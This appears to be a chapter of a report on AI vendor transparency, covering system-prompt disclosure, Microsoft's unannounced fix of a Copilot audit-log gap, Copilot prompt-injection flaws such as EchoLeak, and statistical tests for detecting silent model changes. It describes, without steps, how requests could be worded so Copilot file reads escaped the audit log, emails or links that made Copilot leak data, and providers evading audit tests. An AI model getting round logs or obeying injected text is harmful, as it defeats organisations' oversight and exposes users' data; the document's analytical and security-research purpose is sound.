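The archive also covers less than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five published Claude prompts with copies extracted from the products. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. On average, 76% of the published text, measured in runs of five words, also appeared in the extracted copy, so the published prompts seem to be genuine. Most of the extra words concerned tools and how Claude should use them. Safety rules made up about 35% of the published prompts but only 9% of the extracted ones.

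These percentages are rough because nobody can verify the extracted copies, and the program that sorted the text was right on only 35 of the 48 passages the researchers checked. But the difference in length is too large for sorting errors to explain. Someone who follows the archive could notice that Anthropic had changed how Claude discusses politics but miss a change in how it searches the web. They would also have missed the instruction that made Claude Code's work worse in April 2026, because the archive covers only Claude's chat apps. Anthropic's notes on those apps can also lack detail. In summer 2025 it released two major features with only short announcements on Twitter, and Willison had to work out what they did.

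OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach, describing changes to ChatGPT without showing the prompt. Its January 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational system prompt, for example, doesn't show which instructions changed, so readers have to trust the description. Readers of Anthropic's archive can see the text but must often guess the purpose. OpenAI's Codex is an exception because its code is public. In April 2026 Willison read in that code that OpenAI had told the model never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

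Users have no prompt text to compare with Google's notes on Gemini. If Google changed a Gemini instruction the way xAI changed Grok's, outsiders would have to rely on Google's description or detect the change from Gemini's answers.

### Pinned versions

Developers who build products on a model have some protection against unannounced changes. Many vendors let them pin the model, which means requesting a dated version through the API, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name like gpt-4o that the vendor can point at a newer model. A company that has tested its tax assistant on one version can keep using that version while it tests the next. People who use the chat apps usually can't pin a version.

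Pinning fixes the trained model, but other layers can still change. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without giving it any instructions, and it answered correctly. Training can't supply today's date, so OpenAI must have been adding it in hidden text. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so the hidden text was still there.

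Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the rest of that text, including a default answer-length setting of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm this but thought it was probably accurate. If so, OpenAI could raise the setting to 5, and every product built on GPT-5 might start giving longer answers even though its developer had changed nothing. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, so they don't help here. Faults in serving software, such as Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, can also affect a pinned model.

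Vendors also retire old versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's answers to the same conversations in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the first test question and to the first message pressing it to take a position. Grok 4.3 took a position for 34% of strongly liberal users at the first question alone. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because someone had saved its answers. The comparison can't show whether xAI intended the change.

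### Why vendors say so little

Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for keeping prompts secret. A published prompt might help attackers write text that overrides it, or help users get around safety rules. It might also reveal methods a company spent months developing. A further argument against complete changelogs is that a vendor may adjust a product so often that a full list would make the important changes hard to find.

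Security is a good reason to withhold some prompt text, but probably not most of it. Patsakis and colleagues examined 407 prompts from 62 vendors and found 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as "never" or "must not". Only 56 of these lines concerned harmful content, while 639 concerned the use of tools. Publishing a typical prompt would reveal few safety rules. The tool rules are more sensitive because they could help someone who hides commands in a web page learn how the model decides what to obey. A vendor could withhold those rules and still announce that it had changed them. Fixes for security holes also raise a question of timing, since attackers can exploit published details before every user is protected.

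Nearly all of the 407 prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so keeping prompts secret often fails. But leaks are a poor substitute for an official history. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, about 15,000 words were added or removed from one version to the next, more than ten times as many as in Anthropic's own archive. Patsakis and colleagues think this is mostly because the leaks are unreliable.

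The fear of copying has some basis. About half of the five-word sequences in one prompt for CodeBuddy, a programming assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt of another assistant, Cline, and the sentences introducing the two assistants differ only in the name. A company can publish its rules of behaviour and keep the longer tool instructions private, as Anthropic does. Another compromise is the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include the system prompt in a report to regulators.

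The argument from volume is not very strong for prompts. Anthropic published 12 dated versions of the prompt for its Sonnet models, adding or removing an average of 1,319 words each time. An interested reader can read that much, and software can find the differences. A vendor also cannot safely leave out an edit because it is short, as Anthropic's instruction about wordiness showed.

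## Microsoft's unannounced fix to the Copilot audit log

Security is one of the better reasons vendors have for not announcing a change. In August 2025 Microsoft finished fixing a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and decided not to tell the customers who might have been affected. The public knows about the flaw because Zack Korman, who had reported it, disagreed with that decision and wrote about it.

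### What the log missed

An audit log records who did what in a computer system. For a company's documents, an entry shows which user opened which file, when and from where, according to the German data protection site Dr. DSGVO. A company may need these entries when it suspects that an employee copied the client list before leaving to start a competitor, and a hospital may need them to show who opened a patient's file.

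Copilot can find and summarise a company's documents for an employee, and the audit log should then name the files it used. Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that some of these entries were missing while he was testing a feature that relied on them. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he could also cause the gap on purpose by wording his request in a certain way, so an employee could read a file through Copilot without the log recording it.

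The flaw let people read documents through Copilot without the access appearing in the audit log. Copilot opens files on the user's behalf, so the flaw probably didn't let people read documents they had no permission to see.

Korman had first run into the problem by accident, so he concluded that any organisation using Copilot probably had an incomplete log. His conclusion is plausible, but he had no data from other companies, and he couldn't show an example of it happening by accident because Copilot had shortened his chat history. Microsoft was in a much better position to estimate how many entries were missing, but gave him no figure.

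### Six weeks of correspondence

Korman found the flaw on July 4, 2025, and immediately reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports. On July 7 Microsoft marked his report "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to trigger the flaw themselves. When he went to gather more evidence on July 10, Copilot was already behaving differently.

Under Microsoft's published procedure, engineers start a fix only after they have reproduced the fault. Korman worried that the company had already fixed the flaw and would tell him it couldn't reproduce the problem. He asked what was happening, and Microsoft changed his report's status to "develop" without explaining.

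heise's *AI assistant* describes the July 10 change as an apparent silent fix. It was evidently not the whole repair, because on August 2 Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on August 17 and that he could publish from the next day. On a call on August 14, the company said it had no plans to disclose the flaw itself. Korman's post appeared on August 19. By August 22 the records included details of the files Copilot had used, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

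Korman then learned that Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded the security company Zenity, had found the problem first. In a talk about Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on August 8, 2024, Bargury said attackers could use it to take data "without producing logs", according to Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. The same claim appears in the abstract for a version of the talk that November, in Zenity's *INTENT Summit 2024*.

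Korman believes that this was the same flaw and that Microsoft had left it open for a year. If he is right, customers' logs may have had gaps from August 2024 or earlier. Only Microsoft could give the start date, which is not in any of these accounts.

### Why Microsoft assigned no CVE

Microsoft is the CVE programme's numbering authority for its own products, so it largely decides which of its flaws get a CVE. Cloud companies used to disclose a flaw only if customers had to do something about it, such as install an update. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even if customers didn't need to do anything.

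When Korman asked about a CVE, Microsoft gave its old reason for not issuing one, which was that the fix would reach Copilot automatically and "users do not need to manually update the product". This contradicted both the 2024 policy and what Microsoft had done three weeks before his report, when it published a CVE for EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Copilot leak private data. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the EchoLeak record has the tag for services that run only on the vendor's machines.

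Korman sent Microsoft a link to its policy. The company then said it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", which was the first he had heard of any rating.

Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy, but he thinks the policy falls short of the CVE programme's rules. Under those rules, numbering authorities "should" disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act on it or assess the risk. Korman argues that customers did have a risk to assess. The missing entries would matter to a bank that uses its logs to catch insider theft but might not matter to a bakery, and Microsoft can't know what each customer used its logs for. This is a good argument, but "should" is weaker than "must", so Microsoft could decline to disclose the flaw without breaking a firm requirement.

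The "important" rating may well have been reasonable, since the flaw apparently gave nobody access to new files. But such a rating measures the danger of leaving a flaw open, so it is a poor guide to what customers need to know after the fix. The August fix made new log entries complete but did not correct the old ones. Some Microsoft customers rely on those entries to comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, and Korman's main objection was that nobody would tell them their past logs might be wrong.

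### What an undocumented fix loses

Suppose a company investigated a departing employee in June 2025, found no sign in the audit log that she had opened the client list, and closed the case. If Microsoft had told the company about the flaw, it could have looked again, perhaps at her emails or her conversations with Copilot. Without a notice, it has no reason to doubt its conclusion. Similarly, someone who got a wrong tax deadline from a chatbot the week before the vendor corrected it has no reason to doubt the date unless the vendor tells them.

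In a notice, Microsoft could also have explained how to look for these requests. According to heise, the log contained empty entries for them. If so, customers could have searched for Copilot entries with no file name and examined the suspicious ones. This would have given them a place to start, although many of the entries would have been harmless, because people also ask Copilot questions that don't involve documents.

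Other vendors lose the chance to check their own products for a similar fault, which any assistant that opens files for its users could have. Korman's post lets them test for the symptom, but he could not explain the cause because he could not see Microsoft's code.

Even other teams at Microsoft may not have learned from the Copilot audit log fault. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, failed to log certain administrative actions from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. That period began 12 days after the full Copilot fix was due. The two faults may be unrelated, but outsiders can't tell because Microsoft hasn't published the cause of the first.

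An undocumented fix is also hard to test. Korman could check the July 10 change because he already knew which request to try, but other customers didn't know there was anything to check until he published.

Researchers and vendors sometimes disagree even about whether a repair took place. The security researcher Justin O'Leary reported a flaw in a backup service for Microsoft's Azure cloud on March 17, 2026, and Microsoft rejected his report on April 13, according to Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability*. O'Leary later found new permission checks and his attack failed, which suggested that Microsoft had patched the flaw without announcing it. Microsoft replied that "no product changes were made" (Sharma, 2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*). Others could have settled the dispute if the service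 had a public history of changes.

Finally, a recurring fault looks new to the person who finds it. Korman reported the logging flaw without knowing about Bargury's talk, and an engineer who encounters a similar gap in 2027 will find no CVE for the Copilot flaw.

EchoLeak was better documented, with a public CVE record. In December 2026 the security company Cato Networks published three more ways to make Copilot leak data through an unread email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, "One Year After EchoLeak". Some of the same researchers had found EchoLeak and would have known about it without a CVE, but the record lets their readers look up the earlier flaw and judge whether Microsoft has made enough progress since.

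### When silence is defensible

The best argument for silence is that a public account of a flaw shows other people how to exploit it. This is a serious concern for software that customers install themselves, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the vendor repaired, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI is making this quicker. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) warns that "patches can be studied and reasoned about faster".

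When a vendor fixes a cloud service, attackers get no patch to study, and the vendor can protect every customer without waiting for them to update. This strengthens the case for silence until the fix is complete, because an announcement might be the only hint attackers get. Korman accepted this and waited for the date Microsoft had given him. Once every customer has the fix, copycats can no longer use that flaw against the service.

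Attackers might still use the idea against another company's assistant that has the same weakness, or find a small variation that gets past the repair. The second risk is real for Copilot. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Cato's researchers say that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted text from legitimate instructions. As long as that is true, each published attack may help someone design another one.

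These are good reasons to withhold the method for a while and to warn other vendors privately first, but much weaker reasons to hide that anything happened. Microsoft could have told customers that some Copilot entries before August 18 might not name the files used. That would have helped customers a great deal without helping attackers much.

Security notices, like changelog entries, can become too numerous to read. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers would not want to spend time on CVEs that required no action from them, so it added a column showing whether each one did and let customers filter the list. That seems better than omitting flaws from the list.

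A vendor's silence about a flaw is easiest to defend when the vendor found the flaw itself, fixed it for everyone, has good evidence that nobody exploited it, and left no customer with wrong data. The audit log case met few of these conditions. An outsider found the flaw, and it left gaps in the same log that might have shown whether anyone had exploited it. As heise points out, attackers had probably known the trick since Bargury's talk, so by August 2025 Microsoft's silence mainly kept its customers from finding out.

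### How the incident databases recorded it

Both main public databases have an entry for the flaw, and both entries depend on Korman having published his post. The AI Incident Database's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (2025) is a copy of that post, including his full timeline and quotations from Microsoft, and is the only report under Incident 1218. The editors added "Allegedly" to the incident's title.

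The OECD's monitor based its entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, on six news articles published on August 20 and 21. The entry's machine-written summary is correct that Microsoft had not notified customers. The software labelled the event an "AI incident", although its explanation included the statement "no direct harm is reported". The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so "hazard" would have been the more natural label.

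The monitor has a separate entry for Bargury's talk, OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024). The entry's summary mentions data theft and social engineering but not logs, so someone searching for earlier logging faults would probably miss it.

### Copilot flaws in 2026

In 2026, Microsoft published several CVEs for Copilot flaws that it had fixed on its own servers. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reports three on May 7, all rated critical. Another followed in June, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes one more in August.

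*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's June 4 record of CVE-2026-42824, shows how much the company tells customers about a flaw. Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence, as a form of command injection that lets an attacker obtain information over a network. It says that it has fully dealt with the problem, that users need do nothing, that it knows of no exploitation, and that the "purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency". It doesn't say when the flaw began, how many customers were exposed or why its tests missed the flaw.

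The security company Varonis, which had found the flaw and named it SearchLeak, published a full technical account on June 15, 11 days after customers received a short official notice. Varonis explained that one click on a crafted link could have exposed a victim's emails, calendar and files, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. The flaw had been fixed by then, so copycats could no longer use the link.

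Even a short official record can correct mistakes elsewhere. According to the machine-written explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, Microsoft patched the flaw "after being exploited". Microsoft's record, which anyone can look up by its number, contradicts this. Korman's flaw has no such record for checking the OECD's summary.

The official record sometimes appears after a flaw has been made public. Microsoft fixed the three ReLeak flaws between September 17 and November 15, 2026, and Cato published its findings on December 3. Faisal reports that two of the three CVE numbers were still only "reserved" at that point, with no public details from Microsoft.

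Customers can act on a notice even when they have nothing to install. Security Point Break (2026) suggests that they check their logs and review their settings. This advice assumes the logs are complete, so a flaw in the log itself deserves a notice more than its severity rating might indicate.

Korman's flaw probably wouldn't get a CVE today. The 2026 records follow the same policy Microsoft had when it turned him down, and the June record links to it. Under that policy, Microsoft promises CVEs only for critical flaws, and it decides which flaws are critical. It rated SearchLeak critical even though the flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, which counts as "medium", so outsiders can't use the score to predict which Copilot flaws Microsoft will disclose.

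## How outsiders detect changes that vendors do not announce

Outside researchers can look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same questions at different times and comparing its answers. An early attempt in July 2023 became famous, partly because many people misread it.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots through its API, so users knew that the models had changed, but not how.

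Some of the differences were large. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many people took it to prove. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The programming result also reflected a change in behaviour, because the June version put formatting marks around its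 code, which the automatic checker rejected.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the study that October. With the extra text removed, the share of GPT-4's programs that were correct rose from 52% to 70%. Its accuracy on an even mix of primes and composites fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection was therefore right about the code but perhaps too strong about the primes, since the March version would have scored only 50% if it had always guessed "prime". They had left out composites with a factor below 30, which may have been the ones the March version got right.

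They agreed that a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. A product that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have broken in June, even though the code itself was better. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

A model's average score can change little even when many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse.

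### Telling a change from chance

Language models vary their answers even when nobody has changed them, so a difference between versions has to be compared with the difference between repeated runs of the same version. In an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the questions in June than in March. When the researchers ran the same version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in the other.

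A two-sample test makes this comparison systematically by measuring how unlikely the difference between the two sets of answers would be if both came from the same model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for her tax deadline ten times before a suspected change and ten times after it. At first it answers "April" nine times and "May" once. Later it answers "April" six times and "May" four times (made-up figures). Of all the possible pairs of earlier answers, 80% match. Of the later pairs, 47% match, and of the pairs with one answer from each set, 58% match. The test adds the two figures for pairs within a set and subtracts twice the figure for pairs across the sets:

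0.80 + 0.47 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.11

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. It should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed, because answers should then match across the sets about as often as within them. To judge whether 0.11 is large, she randomly splits all 20 answers into two new sets of ten, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. About 30% of these splits give a result at least as large, well above the usual cut-off of 5%, so the difference could easily be luck. If each set had 100 answers in the same proportions, hardly any splits would give a result that large, and she could be confident that something had changed.

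Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to longer answers by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected about ten continuations of each. They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money). The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four.

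The researchers then examined 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models (the numbers that make them up), so the researchers could run the originals for comparison, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that were detectably different from those of the originals, even though the researchers accepted either of two common levels of precision.

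All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together AI, and the researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.

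When a model's weights are secret, as with GPT or Claude, outsiders can only compare its current answers with ones saved earlier, so someone must have started collecting answers before the change.

### Cheaper tests

Monitoring a model all year costs much more than testing it once. One volunteer project stopped after 40 days because running a benchmark on five models four times a day cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that hourly model equality testing would cost $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

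The researchers' own method costs 14 cents and uses the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens, along with the token the model chose. In the tax example, these would show the probability of "April" falling from 97% to 95% even if the chatbot still answered "April" every time. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities. These vary with server load and hardware, so the test compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of further training on a single conversation.

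However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. Several of the same researchers therefore developed a second method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely reply tokens are almost exactly tied.

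The method works at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the others, so a small change to the model makes no visible difference. When the top tokens are tied, the reply varies between requests, and almost any change to the model will break the tie. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears for an ordinary prompt but grows without limit for a prompt with tied tokens.

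Some outsiders detect changes using border inputs, which are prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two replies. They find these by trying thousands of very short prompts three times each, then regularly send five of them, again three times each. Getting the same reply every time can signal a change. But an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same reply three times to a perfectly tied prompt, so a single prompt would raise many false alarms. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

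The table compares how well the methods detect small changes that the researchers made to open models. The score is roughly the chance that a test finds a bigger difference when the model has changed than when it hasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
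| Model equality testing | Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of replies to five tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border input figures come from a later experiment with more models, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Model equality testing does poorly here mainly because many of these changes were much smaller than the ones it was designed to detect.

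Both cheap methods found changes in commercial services. Using log probabilities, the researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. One was in xAI's Grok 4, and none were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Using border inputs, they tracked 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public changelog in which Together AI said it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

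*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests at a time and publishes the results on a website. The researchers tested it by secretly changing a model on their own server. The system detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next hourly check, with no false alarms. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

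### How many questions it takes

These methods need few test questions because they look for any difference at all. Most users care more about whether the product has become less reliable, and measuring that takes many more questions.

Suppose someone suspects that an update has raised the share of wrong tax deadlines from 3% to 5%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of questions for each version:

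(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many questions. She needs about 3,000 answers in all, and someone has to check each one against the right deadline.

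By this standard, many published comparisons are small. The programming test in the 2023 study had only 50 problems, so the improvement from 52% to 70% meant 35 correct programs instead of 26. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The instruction that Anthropic removed from Claude Code in April 2026 had lowered scores on one test by 3%. An outsider would need about 2,900 programming tasks for each version to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, each costing far more to run than a question about taxes.

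Rare faults are even harder to test for. Suppose a vendor says it has fixed a fault, and a user wants to be 95% confident that it now occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations. She would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be 0.9999 to the power of *n*, which drops below 5% at about 30,000. If she allows for one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials.

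Even 30,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with up to 100 failures per million conversations. The trials also have to resemble real use. Anthropic's bug of March 2026 appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so quick questions would have missed it, however many were asked. If the vendor changes the model during testing, the count has to start again.

Frequent checking can produce many false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every hour, would raise more than 400 a year even if the model never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold for their log probabilities, which makes small or brief changes easier to miss.

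### What a detected change leaves unexplained

Outsiders can now often show that a model or the system around it has changed, but seldom what changed. New weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all alter the first token of a reply. For one endpoint, researchers found that the probabilities had stayed the same while the tokens attached to them had changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. Without the probabilities, they might have mistaken this harmless change for a new model.

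Outsiders usually have to get the reason for a change from the provider. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in summer 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The hosting company Parasail, however, confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

Auditors who guess the cause of a change can accuse a provider unfairly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, studied providers that served the right model but added their own system prompt. Model equality testing wrongly indicated a different model in 67% of these cases, and a newer method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did so in 53%. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate to 7% by examining the model's choice of tools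 instead of its text. An added system prompt is still a change to the service, so these results are errors only if the auditor concludes that the provider swapped the model.

A test that finds no difference is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing a model equality test does not certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this would be risky, since getting caught would hurt the company more than an undisclosed update would.

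The cheap tests are also poor at detecting faults that affect only some requests. When Anthropic's routing bug began in August 2025, it sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If each request had the same odds, a check that sends 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching one of those servers even once. Even if it had, a single odd reply would have looked like ordinary noise.

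These tests all work through APIs, but most people use apps. Such a test would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o on launch day, when it was available only in ChatGPT. Some newer models also hide the reasoning they produce before an answer, so the tester can't see the first token. The researchers had to drop two endpoints for this reason.

Providers could make monitoring much easier. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks them to return log probabilities, at least for models where copying is a minor concern, and to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure. He does not object to small changes as long as users can find out about them and check their own applications.

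### Research on models that no longer exist

Like readers of failure records, readers of scientific papers about hosted models need to know exactly which system the researchers tested, and may want to test it again. Pinned versions help only until the vendor retires them.

For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most frequently used models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In about 42% of these mentions, the vendor had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Peer review can last for much of the time that a model is on the market, and a third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

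The true problem is probably larger, because the researchers assumed that a model doesn't change while it is on sale. Once a model is retired, nobody can check a finding about it by running the same experiment again, but retirement alone doesn't make the finding false.

Researchers who try to repeat older work also run into more ordinary obstacles. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software engineering papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and appeared to come with the necessary code and data, but only five of these were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced the results of two of the five and could not fully reproduce any.

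One of the failures concerned a study of how well language models translate code between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly. When another team tried to reproduce this result in 15 new runs, the average never rose above 56%. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so the team had to guess which version to use. The model may have changed, the team may have picked the wrong version, or the original result may have been too high, and there is no longer a way to tell which.

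Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 studies. Missing files and incompatible software, which are the researchers' responsibility, were at least as common. Angermeir and colleagues found that withdrawal was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. It is also the only one that careful researchers can't prevent. Four of the eight model variants measured in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) went out of service on the same day, a month after the measurements.

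*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that conferences require the API version, access date, settings, saved prompts and sample answers. It also recommends testing at least one open model, which researchers can keep after a commercial service closes if they run it themselves. The name of an open model doesn't guarantee that two researchers used the same system, because hosted versions can change. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found through log probabilities, 34 were in open-weight models that companies hosted for others.

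Saved answers remain useful after a model is no longer available. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the answers they had saved, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw from these that GPT-4 had listed the divisions it needed to do, then given a conclusion without doing them.

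## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

Researchers who detect a change in a model can only ask the vendor to explain it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to report certain failures to the authorities even if nobody asks. This duty takes two forms.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both articles rely on the same definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, quotes in its draft guidance on Article 73. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

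- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must actually have happened, so near misses don't count, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

Only Article 55 has much effect today. It has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so companies don't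 yet have to file the reports Article 73 requires.

### Who reports, and how quickly

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system will report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. In some cases the provider will report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a business using the system must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

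Article 55 is much vaguer. It requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

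The table compares the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* with those in the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
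| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

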